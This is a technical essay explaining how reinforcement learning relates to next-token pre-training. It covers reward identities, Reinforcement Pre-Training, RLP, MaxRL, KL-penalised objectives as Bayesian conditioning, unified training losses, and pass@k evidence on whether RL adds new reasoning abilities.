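Treat each next token as a complete game with one move: given the text so far, s, the model makes a guess a and earns a reward r(a). The policy gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Suppose that a guess earns 1 if it matches the actual next token x, and 0 otherwise. Every term except the one for x disappears, which leaves

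$$\nabla_\theta J = \pi_\theta(x \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$$

Next-token prediction follows the gradient of log π(x | s), where x is the right token and s is the context. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right token follows the same gradient multiplied by π(x | s). *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a reward of 1/π(x | s) cancels this factor and makes the two gradients equal.

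If the model gives the right token a probability of 2%, it will guess that token about once in 50 tries. With a reward of 1 for each correct guess, the average push towards the token is fifty times weaker than in ordinary training, where the data supplies the right token every time. Raising the reward to 50 makes the average push equal to that of ordinary training.

The model therefore learns slowly from the plain reward when it gives the correct token a low probability. An untrained model with K2-Horizon's vocabulary gives each token a probability of about 1 in 250,000, so the training signal would be about 250,000 times weaker.

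The two rewards also lead to different final models. Suppose a phrase in medical records is followed by "headache" 98% of the time and "rash" 2% of the time. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives those same probabilities, but the plain reward is highest when the model always predicts "headache". A model trained on the plain reward for long enough would therefore stop predicting "rash".

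However, 1/π(x | s) is an unusual reward. The model guesses correctly with probability π(x | s) and receives 1/π(x | s) when it does, so its expected reward is always 1, no matter how well it predicts. The gradients match only because the calculation treats the reward as a fixed number at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward rises as the agent improves, and the reward for an action doesn't depend on how likely the agent was to choose it.

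### Reasoning before the next token

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the plain reward but let the model reason before each prediction. In one example, a text about vector length breaks off after "we can go over some". The model's reasoning refers to the formulas the text has just explained, and compares "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates for the next word.

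In Reinforcement Pre-Training, the model writes eight chains of reasoning at each position in a text, each ending in a guess at what comes next. A guess earns a reward of 1 if it matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token. Training makes the chains that led to rewarded guesses more likely. This would let a model work through the plot of the detective novel in Sutskever's example before naming the culprit.

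The training text came from 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. Dong and colleagues used a small model to find and exclude positions where the next token was easy to predict. They started from a model with 14 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) therefore came after ordinary pre-training, despite its name.

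They measured how often the model's top guess was right on other problems from the same collection, at positions of increasing uncertainty:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

RPT made the model three to four points more accurate than direct prediction, about level with a model more than twice its size. Some of that gain may come from the extra practice on competition maths, which the starting model did not get. The second row shows that reasoning did not help at first, so much of the training must have gone into learning how to do this unusual task at all.

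Reinforcement Pre-Training requires a lot of compute. With eight chains of up to 8,192 tokens each, the model might generate about 65,000 tokens to learn from a single position. The main run covered about 256,000 positions. Ordinary pre-training learns from every token in a text in one pass, without generating any text.

The push for unlikely tokens also remains weak. When the model has a 2% chance of success, all eight guesses are wrong 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that position. The algorithm compensates a little by dividing the scores in each group by their spread. With a very large number of guesses, this would make the push about seven times weaker than in ordinary training, instead of fifty times weaker.

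Dong and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 questions with checkable answers. It reached 58.3% on a test of 200 questions, compared with 52.7% for the starting model after the same training. A third model, given ordinary next-token training on the maths solutions before the same 256 questions, reached only 13.0%. This model is a poor baseline because the solutions contain no long reasoning, and training on them alone had badly damaged its ability to reason.

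### Rewarding thoughts that improve a prediction

NVIDIA researchers changed the reward. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) scored each thought by how much it raised the probability of the actual next token:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here c is the thought, and p̄ is a slightly out-of-date copy of the model that predicts without thinking. A thought that raises the probability of the correct token from 2% to 8% gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, as does one that raises it from 20% to 80%. A thought can therefore be rewarded for making an unlikely correct token more likely, even if the model's best guess would still be wrong.

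RLP's reward, averaged over the true distribution of next tokens, equals the amount by which thinking lowers the cross-entropy, which is the loss used in ordinary pre-training. But RLP changes the model only by making some thoughts more likely than others, without also training on the next-token loss directly. The model can therefore learn a new fact from the text only if one of its thoughts happens to anticipate it.

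Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested two models on maths and science questions, before and after a standard course of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

| Model | Average before later training | Average after later training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, ordinary training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| 12 billion parameters, ordinary training | 42.8 | 65.3 |
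| 12 billion parameters, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

*RLP: Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective* describes RLP's gains as compounding with later training, but its lead shrank after that training, from 5.2 points to 2.6 in the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 in the large one. Most of the large model's early lead probably came from learning to reason before answering, which the later training teaches anyway.

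RLP outscored both ordinary training and RPT in comparisons with equal computing power. The model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, at one random position per document. After RLP on 170 million tokens of text, the small model averaged 43.4 on a similar set of tests. Ordinary training used 6 billion tokens for the same computing power, and the model averaged 38.0. Against RPT, RLP scored 42.9 to 35.7.

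### The same text without the rewards

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, compared ordinary training with RPT more fairly. They used 421,000 short maths solutions with no visible reasoning and 152,000 long chains of reasoning in which another model reached the right answer. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model to predict the next token in a mixture of the two. Other copies learned from the long chains first, then used the short solutions for RPT or for a version that predicts a whole sentence. Finally, all the copies had the same reinforcement learning on checkable maths problems.

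| Training before the final stage | Average on six maths benchmarks after it |
|---|---|
| Long chains only | 59.0 |
| Long chains, then RPT | 64.2 |
| Long chains, then sentence prediction with rewards | 63.6 |
| Next-token prediction on the mixture | 67.4 |

RPT on the short solutions helped, since it beat training on the long chains alone, but next-token prediction on them helped more. The reward methods also took over 60 times as much computing time on the same text. Adding either reward method after training on the mixture brought no further improvement.

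Tang and colleagues also found that the model could correctly predict nearly half of the supposedly hard tokens without reasoning. As RPT training went on, the model's reasoning became shorter and settled into a few templates for completing the nearest phrase. When the researchers prevented this, the final results were slightly worse.

This is strong evidence against RPT as a way to use maths text, though the experiment covered only one mixture and no other subjects. It is weaker evidence against RLP, which was not tested. The winning method also involved rewards, because the long chains had to be checked and those with wrong answers discarded, much as in STaR.

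### Which base model suits later reinforcement learning

Before the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model trained on the mixture had by far the lowest scores because it had learned two conflicting formats and often skipped its reasoning. Reinforcement learning soon fixed the format, and this model ended up the best. Choosing a model by its scores before that stage would have ruled it out.

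Wu and colleagues studied the choice of base model by changing the reward in pre-training itself. If p is the model's probability for the right token, they replaced the usual reward of 1/p with

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. A negative β, called the precision setting, increases the reward and concentrates probability on the right token. A positive β, called the diversity setting, reduces the reward and leaves more probability for alternatives. At p = 50%, the usual reward is 2, compared with 2.28 under the precision setting and 1.63 under the diversity setting. At p = 2%, all three are close to 50. Two further versions kept the usual reward for the right token. One also gave a reward of 0.1 to wrong tokens among the model's top 100, and the other gave a penalty of 0.1 to wrong tokens outside the top 100.

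They took three sizes of model through pre-training on 500 billion tokens, mid-training on another 100 billion and reinforcement learning on maths. These are the average scores on six maths benchmarks at the end:

| Reward in pre-training | 4 billion parameters | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.49 | 14.37 | 34.79 |
| Precision | 21.34 | 16.18 | 36.06 |
| Diversity | 21.37 | 14.49 | 32.41 |
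| Penalty for unlikely wrong tokens | 21.25 | 16.50 | 36.02 |
| Reward for likely wrong tokens | 21.19 | 14.74 | 34.13 |

(The 10- and 20-billion models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which is why the 10-billion one can score below the 4-billion one.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that a more precise model does better than a more varied one, even though reinforcement learning depends on trying different things. The two larger models support this, but in the smallest one diversity did equally well, and the gains from precision are only one or two points. All the versions had about the same perplexity at the end of pre-training, so comparing perplexity would not have shown which would gain most from reinforcement learning.

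The amount of pre-training matters too. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. They also trained a model on maths. Models pre-trained for longer improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it.

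Reinforcement learning can nevertheless start early in pre-training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs did not improve at all. A model at this stage rarely gets an answer right, so whether it learns may depend on a few lucky successes.

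### Predicting a sequence

In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded continuations of several tokens, generated without any reasoning beforehand. They used fast-weight models, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory instead of accessing them directly. Small errors can build up in this memory when the model continues from its own output, which it never does during training with teacher forcing.

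The method picks positions where the model's predictions are uncertain and has the model generate the next few tokens. The reward is the average similarity between the model's internal activations for those tokens and its activations for the real ones. "Cars are fast" can therefore get a good reward when the text has "automobiles move quickly", although none of the words match. Hwang and colleagues also kept the ordinary next-token loss so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

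After training with this method on 200 million tokens, a model with 760 million parameters averaged 16.9 on 12 long-text tasks, compared with 13.5 after ordinary training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 17.0 and 15.7. Both models also predicted the next token in books better than models trained only on next-token prediction. The method worked best with five tokens and got worse with seven, so it is still far from working on whole paragraphs.

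### Borrowed tools

RPT, RLP and next-sequence prediction use reinforcement learning to make models better at predicting text. But they still reward agreement with the text. If a web page contains "17 × 6 = 112", RPT rewards the model for predicting 112, while a checker for maths answers would reward 102.

These methods support the engineering version of the unification claim, since the same algorithm can use both kinds of reward. They give less support to the idea that the two kinds of training have the same aim. They also don't answer Sutton's main objection, because the model's guess doesn't affect what the text contains next.

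The single-token identity is a closer link because it makes ordinary pre-training a special case of the policy gradient. It applies to one token at a time, in a context taken from the data. Song and colleagues extend it to whole answers, which takes further work.

The published experiments are all small by the standards of current pre-training. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, calls the use of reinforcement signals in pre-training "a nascent thread". Only Wu and colleagues changed the reward throughout pre-training, and they used 500 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the number used in the first stage of training K2-Horizon's largest model. Their change to the reward for right tokens also amounts to reweighting the ordinary loss, which takes much less compute than generating thoughts. RLP rewarded thoughts at only one position in each document, and its longest runs covered a billion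 tokens of text.

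## One likelihood objective for pre-training and reinforcement learning

When the answer is a single token, ordinary pre-training is a special case of the policy gradient. Whole answers are harder to fit into that scheme because many different answers can be right, nobody has a list of them, and the model has to write one before a checker can score it. An older result connects reinforcement learning to prediction by describing the model that perfect training would produce. A newer method changes how much each question counts, so that every update becomes next-token training on the model's own correct answers.

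### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which a base model answers a question with A 10% of the time, B 22%, C 18%, and D and E 25% each. A, B and C are correct and earn a reward of 1, while D and E earn 0. A model that always answers A gets the highest possible reward, as does a model that answers with any mixture of A, B and C. The reward therefore does not favour keeping the base model's variety.

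If one text scores even slightly higher than the rest, the best policy always produces that text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and code generation in which reinforcement learning made a model's output less fluent and less varied.

Developers often counter this with a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a trained model π and a base model π₀, it is

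$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of extra bits needed to store π's answers using a code designed for π₀. It is 3.3 bits if π always answers A. If π gives only right answers, in the base model's proportions, it is 1 bit, the minimum for any policy that is always right.

Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model is

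$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. With natural logarithms, the whole objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), and only the last term depends on π, so the best choice is π = π*. In Dymetman's example, the formula gives:

| β | A | B | C | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 22% | 18% | 50% |
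| 1 | 14.6% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 38.8% | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 19.9% | 43.7% | 35.8% | 0.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0% |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponential of the reward as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was known from earlier work that treats control as inference.

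The last row of the table is the base model's distribution over answers, conditioned on the answer being right. Sampling from the base model until the checker accepts an answer gives the same distribution without any training. That takes two attempts on average here, and would take 100 if the base model were right 1% of the time.

If reinforcement learning reliably ended up there, that would strongly support the explanatory version of the unification claim, because someone who knew the base model's predictions and had the checker could work out how the trained model would behave.

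### Why training misses that target

A real network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Suppose it can represent only two of Dymetman's candidates. The first is right 93% of the time and gives A, B and C in nearly the ideal proportions. The second is right 98% of the time but answers C 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second scores better on the penalised objective. Dymetman argues that reducing the penalty in practice therefore pushes a model towards a few safe answers, which would explain why pass@k sometimes falls.

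The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, and Dymetman notes that some developers now leave it out.

Korbak and colleagues go further than the Bayesian reading. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty ruins a model, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, so the success comes from matching a distribution rather than maximising reward. This is a fair argument about the form of the objective, but the methods they cite still need something like a reward to define the target distribution.

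Pre-training also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two distributions swapped, as KL(data ‖ model). It averages over the data, so the penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to anything the data contains. The penalised objective averages over the model's own answers, so leaving out most of the right answers can worsen it only slightly. Both objectives have the same best model when the network can represent the target exactly, but their best models can be very different when it can't.

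### From the success rate to its logarithm

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the objective that pre-training uses. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p over all the questions. Maximum likelihood would maximise the average of log p, whose gradient is

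$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Both push the model in the same direction on any one question, but likelihood pushes harder on questions that the model rarely gets right.

The logarithm can be expanded into a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since (1 − p)ᵏ is one minus pass@k, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}1+\tfrac12\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}2+\tfrac13\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}3+\dots$$

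Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, keeps as many terms as there are sampled answers. With T terms, the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p.

The table below also includes GRPO, a popular algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question.

| Success rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 answers | Maximum likelihood |
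|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |

GRPO gives a question the model almost always gets right as much weight as one it almost always gets wrong. MaxRL falls short of full likelihood on the hardest questions because 16 attempts at a question with a 1% success rate usually all fail. More samples reduce the noise in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to likelihood.

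### Fitting a model to its own successes

The likelihood gradient can be rewritten in a way that makes the link to pre-training plain. The success rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct answers, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,y\text{ is correct}\big]$$

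The fraction π(y)/p is the probability that the model writes y, given that its answer is correct. So the update is ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers.

This takes a one-line change in code. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the correct answers and divides by the number of attempts, while MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers. If one of 16 answers is right, it gets a weight of 1/16 under the ordinary method and 1 under MaxRL. If eight are right, their weights add up to 1/2 under the ordinary method and 1 under MaxRL. Every question the model solves at least once therefore has the same total weight in MaxRL.

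Tajwar and colleagues first tested this by training a classifier on photographs, where they could compute the true likelihood gradient. The classifier earned a reward for naming the right category. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary training with the correct labels, while the standard policy gradient made almost no progress from its low starting point.

They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others, and MaxRL with four attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128. They also trained a model with 360 million parameters on school maths problems, making up to 50 passes through the same data. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, but MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and kept improving.

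The largest models had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and trained on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out the right answer, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same coverage.

### Is this really maximum likelihood?

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, had already shown that training on sampled correct answers roughly maximises log p, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly, and that GRPO roughly maximises the arcsine of √p. They see no reason to prefer either to p itself. For a single question, raising any of these raises the others. If a network can learn to answer every question correctly, all three objectives have the same best models, which are always right.

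The choice of weighting matters when training is limited, because it determines which questions get most of the effort. The experiments with photographs and mazes suggest that the effect can be large. But likelihood's advantage here is practical, and another weighting might work better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of weights, 1/p^γ, in which γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 is likelihood. It finds that the best γ depends on how success is measured and how noisy the updates are.

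Davis and Recht also object to the name, because they think log p is a natural maximum likelihood objective only if each question has a single correct answer. Many maths problems have a single correct result, though many different chains of reasoning lead to it. For these problems, p is the probability that the model gives to the result, summed over every chain it might write first. Maximising log p is then ordinary maximum likelihood, with the reasoning as a hidden step. If a model could reason before naming the culprit in a detective novel, and earned a reward for the right name, MaxRL would be training it to predict that name.

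The objection holds in a maze with several valid routes, where training increases only the likelihood that the checker accepts the route.

### How much a model gains by copying its successes

STaR, which Tsilivis and colleagues used in the parity task, trains a model on a whole batch of its correct answers before the model generates more. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) showed that if the model fits its successes exactly, such a step never lowers the success rate but may hardly raise it.

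Suppose a player plays two slot machines equally often, one that pays out 49.5% of the time and one that pays out 50.5%. The better machine produces 50.5% of the player's wins. A model that copies the winning choices therefore picks that machine 50.5% of the time, which raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always choosing the better machine would give 50.5%. If the machines paid out 10% and 90% of the time instead, copying the winning choices would raise the success rate from 50% to 82%.

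Russo proved that, at any decision, the relative gain from copying successes equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the options' success rates to their average. Copying successes therefore works well when the choice strongly affects the chance of success, and poorly when the outcome depends mostly on luck. The Decision Transformer has a more severe form of this problem with lucky outcomes.

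Written answers would avoid the problem if the network could exactly match its own correct answers. The same answer to the same question always gets the same mark, so the network would then be right every time after one round. But some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which the network could reproduce reliably only if it could work out the answer. The short answers in the parity task were lucky guesses.

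### Rewards that are not right or wrong

MaxRL needs a reward of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to any reward between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold τ as a separate pass mark:

$$J=\int_0^1 \log P(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

Suppose one program always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, but this objective ranks the second higher because it has some chance of passing every threshold. That ranking suits a user who can run a program many times and keep the best result, but a user who gets only one attempt might prefer the first program.

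In one experiment, a model trained with the method learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise the average reward failed. In another, models had to make code run faster. Those trained with GRPO or RLOO ended up copying the original code, while the best of 1,024 attempts by a model trained with the new method ran 7.7 times as fast.

### One loss for every stage of training

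Song and colleagues use these results to train a model with a single loss from start to finish:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_s \lambda_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here s is a source of data and λ<sub>s</sub> is its share of the mixture. The sources differ in where the text comes from and how much each token counts:

| Source | Prompt x | Text y that the model learns to predict | Weight of each token in y |
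|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | general text | 1 |
| Mid-training | none | selected text | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | instructions | demonstrations | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | problems | the model's own answers | 1/p̂ if right, 0 if wrong |

The estimated success rate p̂ is the share of sampled answers that are correct. If 4 of 16 are correct, each token in those four answers has a weight of 4.

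Conventional training is the special case in which one source at a time has all the weight. Song and colleagues' system can train on more than one at once. A generator keeps writing and scoring answers with a recent copy of the model, while a trainer takes both those answers and fixed text from a shared store.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also fits this scheme. It trains on the same correct answers but weights each problem in proportion to its success rate, so easier problems count for more.

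### Mixing the stages in a small model

The first experiments used a model with 124 million parameters. It was pre-trained on 20 billion tokens of text and mid-trained on about 800,000 worked solutions to logic puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. Reinforcement learning then introduced clues that combined familiar steps in new ways.

In staged training, these came one after another. In unified training, Song and colleagues mixed the worked solutions into the last fifth of pre-training and kept some in the mixture during reinforcement learning. The best unified models solved more puzzles than the best staged models. They also did better on puzzles with 12 people, which had more people than any puzzle in training.

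Staged training did better with intermediate amounts of compute on puzzles of the sizes used in training. Before reinforcement learning began, the staged model that later became the best had also solved 1.9% of the puzzles with new clue types, while no unified model had solved more than 1.3%. As with Tang's and Wu's base models, scores before reinforcement learning poorly predicted scores after it.

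The unified and staged models differed most clearly in how much they forgot. After pre-training alone, the loss on held-out general text was 2.54. It hardly changed in the unified models but rose to at least 4.14 in the staged ones. The staged model that ended up best at puzzles had a loss of 12.36, which is worse than it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

This staged training is unusually harsh because the model trained only on puzzles for hundreds of millions of tokens. Mid-training for a model such as K2-Horizon uses a broad mixture of data, which should cause much less forgetting.

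### Mixing ordinary text into maths training

Song and colleagues then trained a 760-million-parameter model on 372 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning on about 12,000 maths problems. Unified training mixed text from a further 240-million-token corpus of web pages, code, maths and other material into the reinforcement learning, while staged training used the same corpus beforehand.

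| | Before reinforcement learning | Staged | Unified, no mixing | Unified, 0.5% text | Unified, 5% text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, pass@1 | 12.2% | 24.2% | 24.8% | 24.3% | 23.9% |
| Maths, pass@32 | 57.7% | 68.6% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Coding, pass@1 | 16.5% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 51.0% | 53.0% | 50.2% | 62.0% | 65.1% |
| Change in loss on held-out text | – | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

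Mixing made little difference to maths. It greatly improved performance on science questions and at predicting ordinary text, but it eliminated the improvement in coding that maths training would otherwise have brought. Starting with 2% text and reducing it to zero by the halfway point raised the coding score to 18.9%, which was still below the score from staged training.

The models trained on mixed data also learned better during later reinforcement learning on coding problems. The 5% model started behind the staged model but finished ahead, scoring 25.0% against 22.9% on one benchmark and 32.7% against 29.8% on another.

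A KL penalty did not give the same benefits. A strong penalty limited the rise in loss on held-out text but made the model much worse at maths. The penalty can only hold a model near its starting point, whereas training on more text lets it keep learning. On coding, however, the weaker penalties did better than mixing in text.

### Was it the loss or the mixture?

Developers can mix text with a model's own answers without the identity, although the identity makes this easy. In 2022, OpenAI added a pre-training loss to its reinforcement learning for InstructGPT. To test what the shared loss contributes, Song and colleagues averaged the loss on the worked solutions and the loss from reinforcement learning separately, then added the two averages with a fixed weight. The separate losses often did better on puzzles with 10 or 11 people, but the shared loss did best on smaller puzzles and on those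 with 12 people, and it had one fewer setting to tune. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from mixing the two kinds of data, however the losses are combined.

Likelihood weighting was not always best either. With 2% text in the mixture, ordinary reinforcement learning had slightly higher maths accuracy than MaxRL (24.8% against 24.0%) and answered more science questions correctly, but MaxRL had better coverage (a pass@32 of 69.6% against 67.7%).

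These experiments are good evidence for the engineering version of the unification claim, but only on a small scale. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the larger model tested. Reinforcement learning began only after pre-training had finished, and most runs used a single kind of task. Song and colleagues accept that adapting a finished model to a new task will still require a separate stage.

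### What the shared loss leaves out

In pre-training, the data does not depend on the model. Suppose two phrasings appear in a text collection 70% and 30% of the time. If the model drifts to 90% and 10%, its loss rises and training moves it back towards 70/30. Now suppose the phrasings are two correct answers in reinforcement learning, and the model drifts in the same way. The training target is the model's own correct answers, which are now also split 90/10, so training does not reverse the drift. Each update is still a likelihood step, but the updates do not all raise the likelihood of one fixed data set.

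Another difference is how wrong answers are treated. In the pure likelihood form they have a weight of zero, so the model learns from them only indirectly, through their effect on the success rate. In practice, Tajwar and colleagues subtract a baseline, so if 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has a weight of +3 and each wrong one has a weight of −1. For answers sampled from the current model, subtracting the baseline leaves the average update almost unchanged and usually makes updates less noisy. But the negative weights directly lower the probability of particular texts, which training to imitate a collection of text cannot do.

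The identity also holds only for rewards between 0 and 1 that arrive at the end of an answer, and it does not cover temporal-difference learning.

A more basic problem is that the reward still shapes training, now through the choice of data instead of the formula. If the checker accepted only wrong answers, the loss function would be the same, but training would produce a model that was reliably wrong. Reversing AIXI's rewards has a similar effect. We can therefore predict little about a model's behaviour from the fact that it minimises a likelihood loss unless we also know who or what selected the text.

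One could reply that people select pre-training data too. Developers filter web pages for quality, and much of K2-Horizon's pre-training text came from other models. Song and colleagues' loss also accepts correct answers written by a different model, which makes the step hard to distinguish from supervised fine-tuning. On this view, data sources range from unchecked text to a model's own answers that passed a test, and reinforcement learning is at the second end.

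This reply is largely right about any single update. But over a whole training run, a model that learns from its own answers affects what it will learn from next. If it stops using a method, that method disappears from its data, even if it would have worked on a later problem. In pre-training, a web page that used the method would still be in the data on the next pass. This is the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, and writing the loss as a likelihood does not solve it.

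## What training on checkable rewards adds to a pre-trained model

A model that learns from its own correct answers must first produce some. So it is unclear whether reinforcement learning can create new abilities or only makes a model more likely to use abilities it already learned from predicting text.

### Reward straight after pre-training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known evidence that training on checkable rewards can add a great deal to a pre-trained model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took a base model with 671 billion parameters, skipped the usual fine-tuning on demonstrations, and trained it with GRPO on problems whose answers a program could check. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, but the reward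 depended only on the final answer and the format.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The paper's first version gave a lower final average of 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The model's answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It also sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer.

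The starting score doesn't show how much of the improvement was new ability, because models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Guo and colleagues concluded that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

### More attempts for the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and picture-based problems. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, with k as high as 1,024.

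The trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. One trained model was nearly 30% ahead with a single attempt and still lost its lead with more. Over one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

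They also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was unusual for the base model, and found that it was not. The base model gave the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as its own more typical answers. But the test used only two problems, and perplexity is not very sensitive to a single unlikely step. If one decisive step in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 0.7%.

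Distillation, which trains a model to predict a stronger model's text, gave a different result. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k. Next-token prediction therefore extended what the small model could do, but the training text came from a much larger model that had itself been through reinforcement learning.

### What pass@k can show

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so "the base model could already do it" is trivially true if k, the number of attempts, is large enough. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard reinforcement learning cannot produce an answer that had zero probability at the start, and in practice it can't learn from an answer it never samples.

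Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts the base model is given. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to one half. The base model's pass@256, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, is 2.5%, so an evaluator who stops there will probably call the ability new. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once, and the ability would appear to predate the training.

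Lucky guesses are another difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On rarely solved school maths problems, the base model reasoned soundly at least once for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests.

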